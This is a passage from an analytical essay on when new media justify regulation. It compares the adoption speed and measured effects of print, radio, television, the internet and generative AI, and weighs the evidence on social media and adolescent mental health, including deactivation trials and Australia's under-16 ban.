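The argument is valid, but its second and third steps are not always true. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that regulators often know enough early on, because a new machine may give off a pollutant they already understand. Late control can also work. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. Aviation became very safe because a fairly small number of trained organisations run it and almost everyone agrees that crashes must be prevented.

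Media have few of these advantages. The article says that risks are harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to a technology, because nobody can observe the response until the technology is in use. Rules then have to govern the behaviour of millions of people and are more likely to interfere with their liberties, which in the case of a medium include free speech.

### How much proof is enough?

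If evidence arrives only when a technology has become difficult to control, demanding conclusive evidence amounts to deciding not to control it. But a society that acted on every suspicion would have banned novels. How much proof to require depends on how much harm waiting could do and on whether a mistaken rule can be reversed.

Suppose a rule costs society 10 units a year and, if a medium is harmful, prevents 50 units of harm a year. The medium will last ten years, and after one year everyone will know whether it is harmful. If legislators could act just as easily next year, acting now gains 40 units if the medium is harmful and wastes 10 if it isn't. With *p* as the chance that it is harmful, the two balance when:

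40*p* = 10(1 − *p*), so *p* = 20 per cent

Now suppose that the medium will be too entrenched to regulate next year. Acting now gains all ten years of protection, or 400 units, and still wastes only 10 if the medium turns out to be harmless:

400*p* = 10(1 − *p*), so *p* ≈ 2.4 per cent

Entrenchment has cut the required probability by a factor of eight. But this reduction holds only if legislators repeal the rule when they learn that the medium is harmless. If the rule is permanent too, a mistake means a loss of 100 units, and the required probability returns to 20 per cent. Laws can also become entrenched, as Russia's internet blacklist did.

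Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge wanted societies to keep several options open, prefer technologies with low fixed costs, and make decisions in small steps so that errors would be easy to correct. He did not rely on better predictions, and he distrusted reliance on a few experts. In the 1930s one prominent authority on lead, Robert Kehoe, largely determined what level of exposure counted as safe, and the level was wrong.

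*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) proposes a similar approach to digital media. Under its system of "minimum viable evidence", researchers could start testing remedies before anyone had proved harm. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts would set the threshold for evidence. According to the University of Cambridge, the threshold would fall if a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret. This would remove one incentive to hide evidence, though it could also penalise a company that withheld data for a good reason, such as users' privacy.

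The proposal lowers the standard for testing a remedy but not for imposing a permanent ban. It seems right to use the seven criteria the same way. Rapid spread and a plausible new mechanism could justify a trial with a fixed end date, but a rule that would be hard to repeal should have support from comparisons between places or from experiments.

### Print, radio and television compared

The table applies the criteria to the three older media. "Met" means the evidence supports the criterion for at least one important outcome, not necessarily for every fear about the medium.

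| Criterion | Print | Radio | Television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach and speed | Met: presses in at least 205 cities within about 50 years, though most people could not read | Met: 44 million American sets by 1940 | Met: more than half of American homes by 1955 |
| New mechanism, named in advance | Partly: critics noticed cheap copies early, but the theory of fixed texts came in hindsight | Met: a live voice in millions of homes at once | Partly: film's pictures with radio's reach |
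| Departure from trend | Met: book prices fell for over a century | Not shown for votes | Partly: American turnout fell, and television explains about half of the midterm decline |
| Change follows arrival | Partly: cities with presses grew faster, but printers chose promising towns | Met: votes varied with the signal | Met: turnout in America, club membership in Indonesia |
| Experiments or natural experiments | Partly: early deaths of printers are good evidence, distance from Mainz is doubtful | Met for politics, missing for children | Met for voting and test scores, missing for violence |
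| Large effect | Probably met, but the size is in dispute | Modest in American elections, possibly large in Rwanda | Met for midterm turnout, not for American test scores |
| No adjustment in time, or no way back | Met: censors could not reverse the Reformation | Depends on who held the transmitters | Mostly not met: governments controlled the licences |

Print is the strongest candidate for a real break, but most of the evidence for that break is weaker than the evidence for television's smaller effects. This is largely because researchers have better records of American voters in the 1950s than of German townspeople in the 1520s.

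The entry for radio and trends may look odd because radio did affect how Germans voted, but the evidence does not show that it caused a discontinuity in the vote. The Nazi vote soared even while the republic's broadcasts were holding it back slightly, because other causes, including mass unemployment, were much stronger. Comparisons between places can detect such an effect when the national trend hides it.

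Television's mechanism is hard to classify as new or old because cinema already had moving pictures and radio already reached the home. Williams observes that television also took over radio's system of central transmitters and household sets, and at first mostly showed events that were happening anyway, such as a coronation or a football match. A critic in 1950 could reply that moving pictures at home every evening were new to children, even though cinema and radio were not. Both descriptions are accurate, so calling the mechanism "partly" new is a judgement about how much the combination mattered.

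Comparing the size of effects across media is harder still. Per standard deviation of signal, Coughlin's effect on Roosevelt's vote was about twice as large as Mediaset's on Berlusconi's. This does not make radio twice as powerful as television, because a standard deviation of signal does not represent the same amount of listening as it does of viewing. The radio estimate is also for a priest attacking a president everyone knew, while the television estimate is for the delayed effect of light entertainment on support for a new party.

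The effect of print is hard to judge because it depends on the counterfactual. Europeans were already printing from carved wooden blocks before Gutenberg, and somebody else might have developed movable type a few decades later. The effect of printing could be enormous compared with a Europe that never had a press, but the effect of Gutenberg's invention would be much smaller compared with a Europe that got one in 1490. Even so, a forty-year delay might have left Luther with far fewer printers in 1517.

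How well societies could adjust to radio varied. American broadcasters could silence Coughlin, but in Germany the government that might have restrained the stations was using them, and in Rwanda RTLM had allies in the ruling party. Nor could any later rule undo the killings by RTLM's listeners.

Television was easier to control than its effects. American regulators could freeze new licences for years, but in Italy, early exposure to Mediaset television was still affecting votes almost three decades later.

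## Do newer media spread faster than older ones did?

Reach and speed are the easiest criteria to check because they only require counting. In the United States, newer media have not always spread faster than older ones. Television went from a tenth of homes to four-fifths in about seven years, and the internet took about twice as long to do the same among adults. Generative AI has probably reached half of working-age adults faster than television reached half of homes, but some of the people counted as AI users only use a chatbot occasionally.

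### From 10 to 80 per cent

Starting the clock at 10 per cent avoids an argument about when each medium began.

| Medium | Unit | 10% | 50% | 80% | Years from 10% to 50% | Years from 10% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Homes | About 1902 | 1946 | 1962 | 44 | 60 |
| Radio | Homes | 1925 | 1931 | 1940–43 | 6 | 15–18 |
| Television | Homes | 1950 | 1953 | 1957 | 3½ | 7 |
| Internet | Adults | 1995–97 | 2000 | 2011–12 | 3–5 | 14–17 |
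| Social media | Adults | 2006 | 2011 | Depends on whether YouTube counts | 5 | Unclear |
| Smartphone | Adults | Before 2011 | 2013 | 2019 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Generative AI | Adults aged 18–64 | Probably 2022–24 | 2025 | Not yet | Under 2½ | Not yet |

Most of the dates for telephones and television come from the Census Bureau's *Selected Communications Media* (2003). The early radio dates are based on the share of homes with a set, calculated by dividing the counts in the Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Households With Sets* by the number of homes in the country. The two tables give different figures for radio's reach in 1940, 73 per cent of homes and about 80 per cent.

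The figures for the later media come from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026) and *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026), Perrin's *Social Media Usage* (2015), and a quarterly survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026). The dates when the telephone and the internet reached 10 per cent adoption are rough, because they depend on estimates of early users in Hannemyr's *The Internet as Hyperbole* (2003). The date for AI assumes that fewer than a tenth of adults used it before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

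Television and the internet took about the same time to get from 10 to 50 per cent adoption. Television then went from half of homes to 80 per cent in under four years, while smartphones took six years and the internet more than eleven. In January 1952, 34 per cent of homes already had a television set, even though a freeze on new licences had limited the country to 108 commercial stations.

The table compares homes with people, which can make older media seem to have spread faster. Families share sets, so a medium can reach most homes while few people own it. If each of four people in a home had a 20 per cent chance of owning a radio, independently of the others, 59 per cent of such homes would have at least one (1 − 0.8⁴). Home broadband is a fairer match for a television set, since a family normally shares one connection, but it spread even more slowly than internet use did. Pew Research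 Center found that 11 per cent of adults had it in May 2002 and 51 per cent in September 2007. The share peaked at 80 per cent in 2023 and has since slipped to 78.

How fast a medium spreads seems to depend at least as much on what it is for and what it needs to work as on when it arrived. Between 1929 and 1933, in the worst of the Depression, the share of homes with a telephone fell from 42 to 31 per cent, while the number with a radio nearly doubled. *Household Appliances and the Use of Time* (Bowden and Offer, 1994) found that appliances for entertainment spread faster than appliances for housework in both the United States and Britain. Telephones and cable television also needed a wire to every house. Cable was newer than broadcast television and offered more to watch, but it took about fifteen years to go from a tenth of television homes to half.

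Averages for all adults also obscure differences by age. Perrin reports that social media use among Americans aged 18 to 29 rose from 12 per cent in 2005 to 80 per cent in 2011. That is about as fast as television spread through homes. Among people over 64, only 13 per cent used social media in 2011. These figures are good evidence that social media spread among young people at record speed, or close to it.

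### The "50 million users" comparison

According to a much-repeated comparison, radio took 38 years to reach 50 million users, television took 13 and the internet took 4. Hannemyr traced these figures to a graph in a 1997 report by the investment bank Morgan Stanley. The US Department of Commerce put the graph into words the following year, and other writers then applied the numbers to different places. One book gave nearly the same figures for listeners "world-wide", and a financial newsletter gave the original figures for Asia and credited them to the bank Goldman Sachs.

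Hannemyr could not explain where Morgan Stanley's numbers came from, but the bank seems to have counted homes for radio and television and people for the internet. Its graph started radio in 1922, and by the Census Bureau's count, 50.2 million American homes had a radio 38 years later, in 1960. The graph started television in 1950, and the Bureau counted 50.3 million homes with a television 13 years later, in 1963. The Commerce Department made the mismatch between homes and people worse by relying partly on estimates of internet users worldwide.

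Radio, television and the internet each passed 50 million American users in under ten years, by Hannemyr's count, which includes everyone living in a home with a set or a connection. He counted from 1920 for radio, 1945 for television and 1989 for the internet, when companies began selling access to the public. Ten years after each date, radio had 56 million users, television 80 million and the internet 79 million. Because the population more than doubled between 1930 and 1999, the shares of Americans differ more, at roughly 46 per cent for radio, 48 per cent for television and 28 per cent for the internet.

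His starting dates are reasonable, but so are others. The network that became the internet began running in 1969, and the Mosaic browser, which made the web easy to use, came out in 1993. The internet took 31 years to reach half of American adults if we count from 1969, but only 7 if we count from 1993. Field notes in *Communications* that openly commercial businesses could not use the internet until 1992, and a survey reported in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Internet & Tech* found that 42 per cent of American adults had still never heard of it in 1995. Both facts favour a later starting date. But if the internet gets a later date, radio should too, because it was used as a wireless telegraph for a quarter of a century before anyone broadcast to homes.

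Hannemyr's correction did little to stop people from repeating the figures. He keeps a list of works that cite his article, and the first, in a leading computing journal, credits him with having "empirically demonstrated" that the internet spread far faster than earlier media.

### How many people use AI?

Comparisons between AI and the internet have some of the same problems. Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024) reported an early finding from the economists' survey that 39.4 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch. The internet had reached 20 per cent after two years, and personal computers 20 per cent after three. The internet figure holds only if counting starts in the mid-1990s. On Hannemyr's dates, the internet had reached about 2 per cent of Americans after five years.

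Unlike radio and television, ChatGPT also launched when most people already had the equipment to use it. By 2023, 95 per cent of American adults were online and 90 per cent had a smartphone, so most people could try a chatbot in a minute without buying anything. A family that wanted television in 1950 had to buy an expensive set and live within range of a station. AI therefore spread quickly partly because the internet was already widespread.

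The current version of Bick and colleagues' series puts generative AI use at 44.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2024, 51.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and 61.8 per cent a year later. If it kept gaining ten points a year, it would reach 80 per cent in 2028, three years after passing half, which would be slightly faster than television. But internet adoption slowed at this stage, partly because older people were slow to go online, and the AI series leaves out everyone over 64.

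Other surveys from the first half of 2026 produced quite different figures. Pew found that 49 per cent of adults used AI chatbots, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*. Edison Research found that 65 per cent had used an AI platform in the past week, up from 52 per cent three months earlier, according to PPC Land (2026). There should be fewer weekly users than total users, so the surveys must differ in whom they reached or in how people understood the questions.

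The answer also depends on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 21 per cent of American adults used AI daily in their personal lives in November 2025, 16 per cent used it weekly, 26 per cent occasionally and 38 per cent never. AI had therefore reached about 63 per cent of adults if any use counts, but 21 per cent if only daily use does. Social media figures vary in the same way. In 2025, 84 per cent of adults said they ever used YouTube (Pew Research Center, 2025), but only 48 per cent used it daily, according to MarketingProfs' summary of the same survey.

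The polling firm Verasight says Americans have embraced AI faster than they did television. That is probably true of the time each took to reach half the population, if occasional users count. But a home that bought a television in 1950 typically had it on for hours every day.

How widely AI has spread at work also depends on whether one counts firms or people. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 per cent of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while about 41 per cent of people used generative AI for their work. Both figures can be true because large firms employ many people and some workers use AI before their employer adopts it. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports that, in Gallup's surveys, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 21 per cent in mid-2023 to 50 per cent in February 2026. Gallup's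 figure for the third quarter of 2026 was 53 per cent, but that includes people who used AI only a few times a year, and only 16 per cent used it daily.

### Faster between countries

Newer technologies seem to reach other countries sooner. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers fifteen technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag was shorter for newer technologies. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted a technology, but falling further behind in how intensively they used it.

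This is compatible with the American figures. Comin and his co-authors measured how long technologies took to reach a country, while the American figures measure how quickly they spread once a tenth of the population had them. Many of the technologies Comin and his co-authors studied, such as steamships and railways, were also not media.

Comin and Hobijn's earlier data also went into a popular chart, Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2017). The chart combines figures from more than fifteen other sources, so a curve can bend simply because the source changed.

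### Hours a day

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) write that AI's effect on the economy depends on the "speed and intensity of adoption", and the effects of media depend on both too. Intensity is harder to compare over time, because researchers have measured it in different ways. The New York children of the mid-1930s listened to the radio for one to three hours a day. The four and a half hours of television in 1950 were for a whole household, so individual members may have watched less. By the 1990s, industry estimates gave the average American about four hours of television a day and three of radio, often in the background. In 2023, American teenagers told Gallup they spent an average of 4.8 hours a day on social media.

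That is more than the children of the 1930s spent with radio, but the teenagers were estimating their own use, and some of those hours overlapped with television or homework. Phone use is especially hard to measure in hours because people pick up their phones so often and so briefly. Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are especially likely to say they use their smartphone* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which 26 per cent of adults said they used their phone "almost constantly" and another 60 per cent said several times a day. Someone who glances at a phone a hundred times a day for ten seconds each uses it for only about 17 minutes, but may be interrupted throughout the day.

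New media have usually taken time from older ones without replacing them. People switched from radio to television in the evenings, but the share of homes with a radio never fell below 91 per cent afterwards and reached 99 per cent in 1970. They listened in the car, the kitchen and the bedroom instead. Bowden and Offer found that television also reduced the time people spent on housework, which washing machines and vacuum cleaners had not done. Phones have not replaced television either. Americans still watched about 2.6 hours of it a day in 2024, according to the government's time-use survey.

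Newspapers and landlines declined more. Total newspaper circulation was slightly higher in 2001 than in 1950, but the number of homes had more than doubled, so sales fell from about 1.2 papers per home to 0.5. Cell phones largely replaced landlines. The Geography of Transport Systems' *US Household Penetration of Telecommunications, 1920-2025* reports that only 20 per cent of American homes had a landline by 2025.

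### Why speed and hours don't show an effect

In the 1980s, the video recorder spread from a tenth to half of American homes with televisions in a little over three years, about as fast as television itself had spread. The telephone took 44 years to do the same. Few people would say the video recorder changed American life more than the telephone did, so the speed at which a medium spreads is a poor guide to its effect.

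Hours of use and reach are also poor substitutes for evidence of an effect. Television took up much of American children's free time in the 1950s but barely changed their test scores. The Rwandan radio station RTLM had a patchy signal, yet it may have drawn tens of thousands of Rwandans into the genocide.

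## Does social media meet the criteria?

Social media reached young Americans about as fast as television had reached homes, so it meets the criterion of reach. Debate over the other six criteria mostly concerns adolescents' mental health.

### The case that this time is different

Haidt and Rausch (2026) make two separate claims in *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the *World Happiness Report*. They argue that the platforms are not reasonably safe for adolescents who use them in the ordinary way. They also argue that the platforms' spread in the early 2010s was a substantial cause of the rise in depression, anxiety and self-harm that followed in many Western countries, though they admit that this claim is harder to prove.

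Their case starts from timing. By about 2012 most American teenagers had replaced their flip phones with smartphones, and that year Facebook bought the photo-sharing app Instagram. Greenfield reports that among American girls aged 10 to 14, emergency visits for self-harm have risen by 188 per cent since 2010 and suicides by 167 per cent. Haidt and Rausch find similar deterioration in the other English-speaking countries, the Nordic countries and much of Western Europe. In an international survey of 15-year-olds, life satisfaction fell significantly between 2015 and 2018 in 40 of 47 countries and territories.

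In *Yes, Social Media Really Is a Cause of the Epidemic*, Haidt answers the charge of moral panic with the story of the boy who cried wolf. He grants that sceptics have been right more often than not about alarms over novels, comic books and video games. But the wolf does come in the story, and Haidt thinks the real harm from social media began in about 2012.

That essay was a reply to *The great rewiring* (Odgers, 2024), a review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*. Odgers, a psychologist, writes that hundreds of researchers have looked for the large effects Haidt describes and found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". Where distress and social media use are linked over time, she thinks the reason is that young people who are already troubled use the platforms more, or differently. She suspects older causes of the distress, including discrimination, the opioid epidemic and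 the lasting effects of the 2008 financial crisis on poor families. She also says the platforms need considerable reform.

Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, notes that the recent rise in American suicides was not limited to teenagers. Mchangama and Kosseff add that even if the harms are as bad as Haidt believes, a ban might not fix them. In a passage that Techdirt quotes, they cite a 2024 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which did not support the conclusion that social media had changed adolescent health across the population. They also reject the comparison with tobacco, because social media can help teenagers who are ill, bereaved or excluded, a benefit nobody claims for smoking.

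Judged by the criteria, social media does better than the sceptics allow and worse than Haidt and Rausch believe.

| Criterion | Verdict for adolescent mental health |
|---|---|
| New mechanism, named in advance | Partly met: some mechanisms are new, but the theory came after the rise in distress |
| Departure from trend | Met in the United States and several other Western countries |
| Change follows arrival | Partly met: within countries, but not consistently between them |
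| Experiments or natural experiments | Disputed: small average benefits from cutting down, with almost no evidence on children |
| Large effect | Disputed, and nobody has a comparable figure for earlier media |
| No adjustment in time, or no way back | Partly met: laws came late and work poorly so far |

### What is new about it

Some of the harm that Haidt and Rausch describe involves mechanisms familiar from older media. In an American survey they cite, 45 per cent of teenagers said social media cut into their sleep, a form of displacement. Other mechanisms have no counterpart in radio or television. For example, strangers can contact children and ask them for photographs. In Instagram's survey of its own users, 13 per cent of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous week.

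Social media's most distinctive mechanism works on groups. In a 2023 study led by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn, American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. If most other students on campus would quit too, they were on average willing to pay for it to happen. Haidt and Rausch call this a trap, because anyone who leaves alone loses touch with friends. A child without a television in 1955 missed some playground conversation, but her friends didn't use television to arrange to meet.

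The theory does less well at predicting harm in advance. The psychologist Jean Twenge first raised the alarm in 2017, when teenage distress was already rising, so she and Haidt were explaining a rise they knew about. The theory is also hard to refute with surveys. In *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*, Haidt imagines that phones did all their damage by emptying the places where teenagers used to meet. Teenagers who stayed off social media would then suffer as much as those who used it, and surveys would show no correlation between hours of use and distress. His logic is right, but if a correlation of zero can't count against the theory, researchers have to test it by comparing whole communities.

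### The turn in 2012

American figures on teenage depression do show a break from the earlier trend. Rates were fairly flat in the 2000s. In the figures Haidt and Rausch use, the share of teenagers who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by more than 150 per cent between 2010 and 2021, and most of the rise came before the pandemic.

Odgers's explanation fits this timing badly. The rise began about four years after the financial crisis, as the economy was recovering. Twenge found that after 2012 depression rose faster among teenagers from families with at least twice the poverty-line income than among poorer teenagers. If the crisis had hurt poor families most, the reverse should have happened. Haidt also doubts that American school shootings or poverty could have made girls in Australia harm themselves.

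Ruling out one rival explanation doesn't establish the theory, as the case of the telegraph and newspaper bias showed. Haidt wrote in 2023 that no other theory explained the timing internationally, but researchers may not have thought of the right one. More recent figures also fit his theory poorly. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, the share of adolescents with a major depressive episode fell from 20.8 per cent in 2021 to 15.4 per cent in 2024, without a comparable fall in social media use. Hours on social media can't explain that decline, though it doesn't refute the theory, because the pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure.

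### Countries, colleges and broadband

If social media alone were enough to make young people unhappy, they should have become less happy wherever it spread. The *World Happiness Report* chapter reproduced in *Happiness and social media* (2026) notes that outside North America and Western Europe, young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults', although social media is equally common there. Heise online's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) reports that in some regions the young are happier than they were twenty years ago. Odgers cites an analysis of 72 countries that found no consistent link between the spread of social media and well-being. Social media could still be harmful when combined with something particular to the West, but then it would be only part of the explanation.

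Comparisons within countries favour Haidt and Rausch. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared how students' answers to a health survey changed at colleges that had just gained access to Facebook and at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. Selective colleges got Facebook first, as big cities got television first, but comparing changes within each college removes the effect of lasting differences between colleges.

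Facebook reached a whole campus at once, so this study's estimate includes the effects that students had on one another, which experiments in which single users quit can't measure. But the students were mostly adults, and they used a website that had no "like" button and that hardly anyone could open on a phone. We therefore can't infer from this study how TikTok affects a 12-year-old girl, who might be more vulnerable or might use the app differently.

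Other researchers have followed the spread of fast internet connections. Haidt and Rausch list studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health worsened after broadband arrived, especially among young women and girls. In Spain, hospitals diagnosed more behavioural and mental disorders among adolescent girls. Haidt and Rausch found one study with the opposite result. It covered American broadband between 2000 and 2008, before most teenagers had social media, and the researchers attributed the gains in well-being mainly to a better local economy.

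These studies are fairly good evidence that something about fast internet hurt some adolescents. They are weaker evidence that social media was the cause, because broadband also brought them games, pornography and streamed television.

### Which comes first?

Researchers who follow the same adolescents for several years can check whether social media use predicts later distress or distress predicts later use. Haidt and Rausch cite a 2025 analysis of the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, a large American project, in which increases in social media use predicted later depression. Other researchers who used the same data found that earlier depression and anxiety did not predict later use, contrary to Odgers's suggestion. But a study of about 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester, published in the *Journal of Public Health*, found no sign that heavier use led to later symptoms. Platformer's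 *What a big study of teens says about social media* (2026) says only that the researchers detected no harm.

Even if heavier social media use clearly came before depression, a third factor could have caused both. For example, losing her friends in September might lead a girl to spend more time online by Christmas and to become depressed by Easter.

### What happens when people cut down

Random assignment removes that problem. In an early trial, the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues randomly assigned 2,743 American adults either to deactivate Facebook for a month or to keep using it as usual. Those who deactivated it reported slightly greater well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Many smaller trials followed, and in 2025 researchers pooled their results in several ways.

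| Analysis | Trials | Average benefit of cutting down, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | 27 | 0.09, not clearly different from zero |
| Ferguson's trials, under a week | Part of the 27 | −0.18, meaning people felt worse |
| Ferguson's trials, over a week | Part of the 27 | 0.16 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 | 0.19 for depression, 0.28 for anxiety, 0.22 for well-being |

Ferguson concluded that his result undermined the claim that cutting down on social media improves mental health. Haidt and Rausch object that some of his studies didn't test a reduction at all, and that he combined longer trials with trials of a day or two, in which people may go through something like withdrawal. Separating the trials by length supports their objection, although critics who divide trials after seeing the results can often find a division that suits them. Burnell and colleagues' larger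 analysis is better evidence because it found benefits without relying on Ferguson's selection of studies.

Not all newer trials support it. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* describes three studies of 644 iPhone users under 30, who sent in screenshots of their screen time. The researchers told some of them to limit social media for three weeks, generally to half an hour a day, and found no meaningful improvement in depression, anxiety or loneliness.

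All these trials share a weakness, because participants know whether they have given up social media. Someone who has read that Instagram causes depression may report feeling better without it only because they expected to. Drug researchers can address this problem by giving half the patients a sugar pill, but researchers studying social media have no equivalent placebo.

The trials also left out the age group that governments are now banning from social media. Monika Neff Lind, Stephen Schueller and Odgers (2026) collected 40 randomised trials of cutting back on social media and, as ScienceBlog reports, found none that included anyone under 16. Haidt and Rausch think adult trials understate the harm to children, because the brain changes quickly in puberty. They could be right, but these trials can't show whether they are.

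One expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence* criticises the authors' ties to industry, since Odgers sits on a YouTube advisory committee on families. Haidt, who wrote a bestseller on the subject, also has a stake. Anyone can check the ages of the participants in the 40 trials, and neither interest affects them.

### Australia's age limit

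Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required the main platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Smithsonian Magazine's *Australia's Social Media Ban for Teens May Not Be the Best Solution* notes that some researchers hoped the law would serve as a natural experiment. The law could also test the theory about groups, because in principle all children under 16 leave at the same time.

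So far, most Australian children under 16 are still using social media despite the ban. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first report of the regulator's official evaluation, compares surveys from just before the law and about three months after it. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. People can watch many videos without an account, so the share using social media at all fell less, from 86 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*. Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents over a similar period and found that more than 85 per cent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026).

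The regulator's figures suggest that many teenagers didn't need to be clever to keep their accounts, although Odgers explains such results by saying, in an article from UC Irvine, that teenagers are "just too clever for bans". The most common reason children gave for still having an account, at 50.2 per cent, was that the platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age. Another 37.1 per cent had listed their age as 16 or over.

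Most children reported little or no change in their well-being, which is what we should expect whether or not social media is harmful. Suppose that giving it up improves a child's well-being by 0.2 standard deviations. If 5 more children in every 100 have given it up, the average improves by:

0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 standard deviations

A follow-up survey of about 1,000 children and parents can't detect a change that small.

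Children's beliefs about their peers changed more. The share of children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 per cent, and the share who thought that those without it were missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 per cent. If Haidt and Rausch are right about the trap, this is how it would begin to weaken. But the share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent, which could mean some children had started to hide it. The evaluation's twelve-month survey is due in November and December 2026.

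Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), a small study for the British government, asked teenagers aged 13 to 17, the age group that the trials missed, to try one of three restrictions. According to EMARKETER's summary, *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*, removing the apps helped concentration and family time most but caused the worst social difficulties. An overnight curfew was the easiest to keep to and improved sleep most consistently. The study relied on what families reported, so it can't measure the size of any effect, but it suggests that protecting sleep may bring some of the benefit without cutting teenagers off from friends.

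### Phones in schools

A school phone ban affects all pupils at once, so it offers another test of group effects, though only during school hours. Sara Abrahamsson (2024) studied Norwegian middle schools that introduced bans at different times and found that bullying fell and girls sought less help for psychological symptoms. Haidt relies on studies like this one when he recommends phone-free schools.

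A larger, later American study, *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott et al., 2026), was less encouraging. It examined schools across the country that made pupils lock their phones in pouches, and found effects close to zero on test scores, attendance and bullying. A ban may still be worth having if it makes lessons calmer. But neither study isolates the effect of social media, because locking up a phone also removes access to games, music and messages from parents.

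### Is the effect large?

The dispute over the size of the association goes back to a 2019 study by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski. They analysed surveys of more than 350,000 British and American adolescents and found that digital technology use explained 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. They compared this with the link between well-being and eating potatoes.

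Haidt objected that the figure covered all digital technology, including films and games, and combined girls with boys. When he and Twenge reran the analysis for girls and social media alone, they got a correlation of about 0.20, or 4 per cent of the variation. They also didn't adjust for some psychological traits that Orben and Przybylski had adjusted for. If social media worsens such a trait, adjusting for it hides part of the harm. If the trait drives girls to social media, failing to adjust for it exaggerates the harm. Researchers can't tell which is the case from a survey taken only once.

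The two sides now roughly agree on the correlation. Orben's 2020 review put it between 0.10 and 0.15 for social media use in both sexes combined, and Haidt puts it somewhat above 0.15 for girls. They still disagree about what it means, partly because a weak correlation is compatible with a large difference between the heaviest and lightest users. Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who used social media for five hours a day or more were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour.

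Haidt and Rausch also estimate the effect of a general reduction in social media use. They use a well-being scale with a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests clinical depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.6 per cent of people score below 41. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, the average from the trials, the share would fall to about 5 per cent, a drop of one-third. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate assumes that the benefit comes from the reduction rather than from participants' expectations, that it lasts, and that the most depressed people gain as much as everyone else.

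They also assume that less is always better when they extrapolate from a 13 per cent rise in the odds of depression for each daily hour of use. Reason (2026) points to evidence that moderate users do better than either heavy users or abstainers. If so, cutting from five hours a day to one might benefit a teenager, but cutting from one hour to none might not.

Other influences may matter more. Commbox's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) quotes the same report's comparison of social media with belonging at school. For girls in Britain and Ireland, moving from a low to a high sense of belonging was associated with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as the gain associated with moving from heavy to light social media use. Across 47 countries, it was six times as large. A small effect can still matter when it reaches many people. In WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report*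 (2026), the research group HLI makes this argument about an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, which it expects many scholars to call trivial.

We cannot compare social media's effect on depression with television's, because the best studies of television's arrival measured other outcomes and no one gave children in 1950 a depression questionnaire like those used today.

### Democracy

In an essay on NYU Stern's site, Haidt has also argued that social media is undermining democracy. Some critics think he blames the wrong medium. Columbia Journalism Review's *Have the dangers of social media been overstated?* cites Yochai Benkler and his co-authors, who trace America's problems to a media imbalance that developed over decades, and Micah Sifry, who points to television.

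During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed instead of an algorithmically ranked one for three months. In another, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 35,000 users and paid roughly a quarter of them to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the vote. Neither team found a significant change in political polarisation. This is good evidence that a few weeks of ordinary use did little to change how individuals felt about the other party. The experiments didn't test whether social media changed how politicians and journalists behave, which would also affect people who had logged off.

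### Research and law that arrive late

Orben and Matias begin their argument about slow research with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died by suicide in 2017. The inquest concluded that depression and "the negative effects of online content" had led to her death, while scientists were still debating whether such content causes harm in general. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, companies release products first and leave safety research to independent scientists, who lack money and data. Good evidence therefore comes late, which weakens governments' ability to regulate and leaves companies with even less reason to fund research. By the time a study is finished, the product may have changed.

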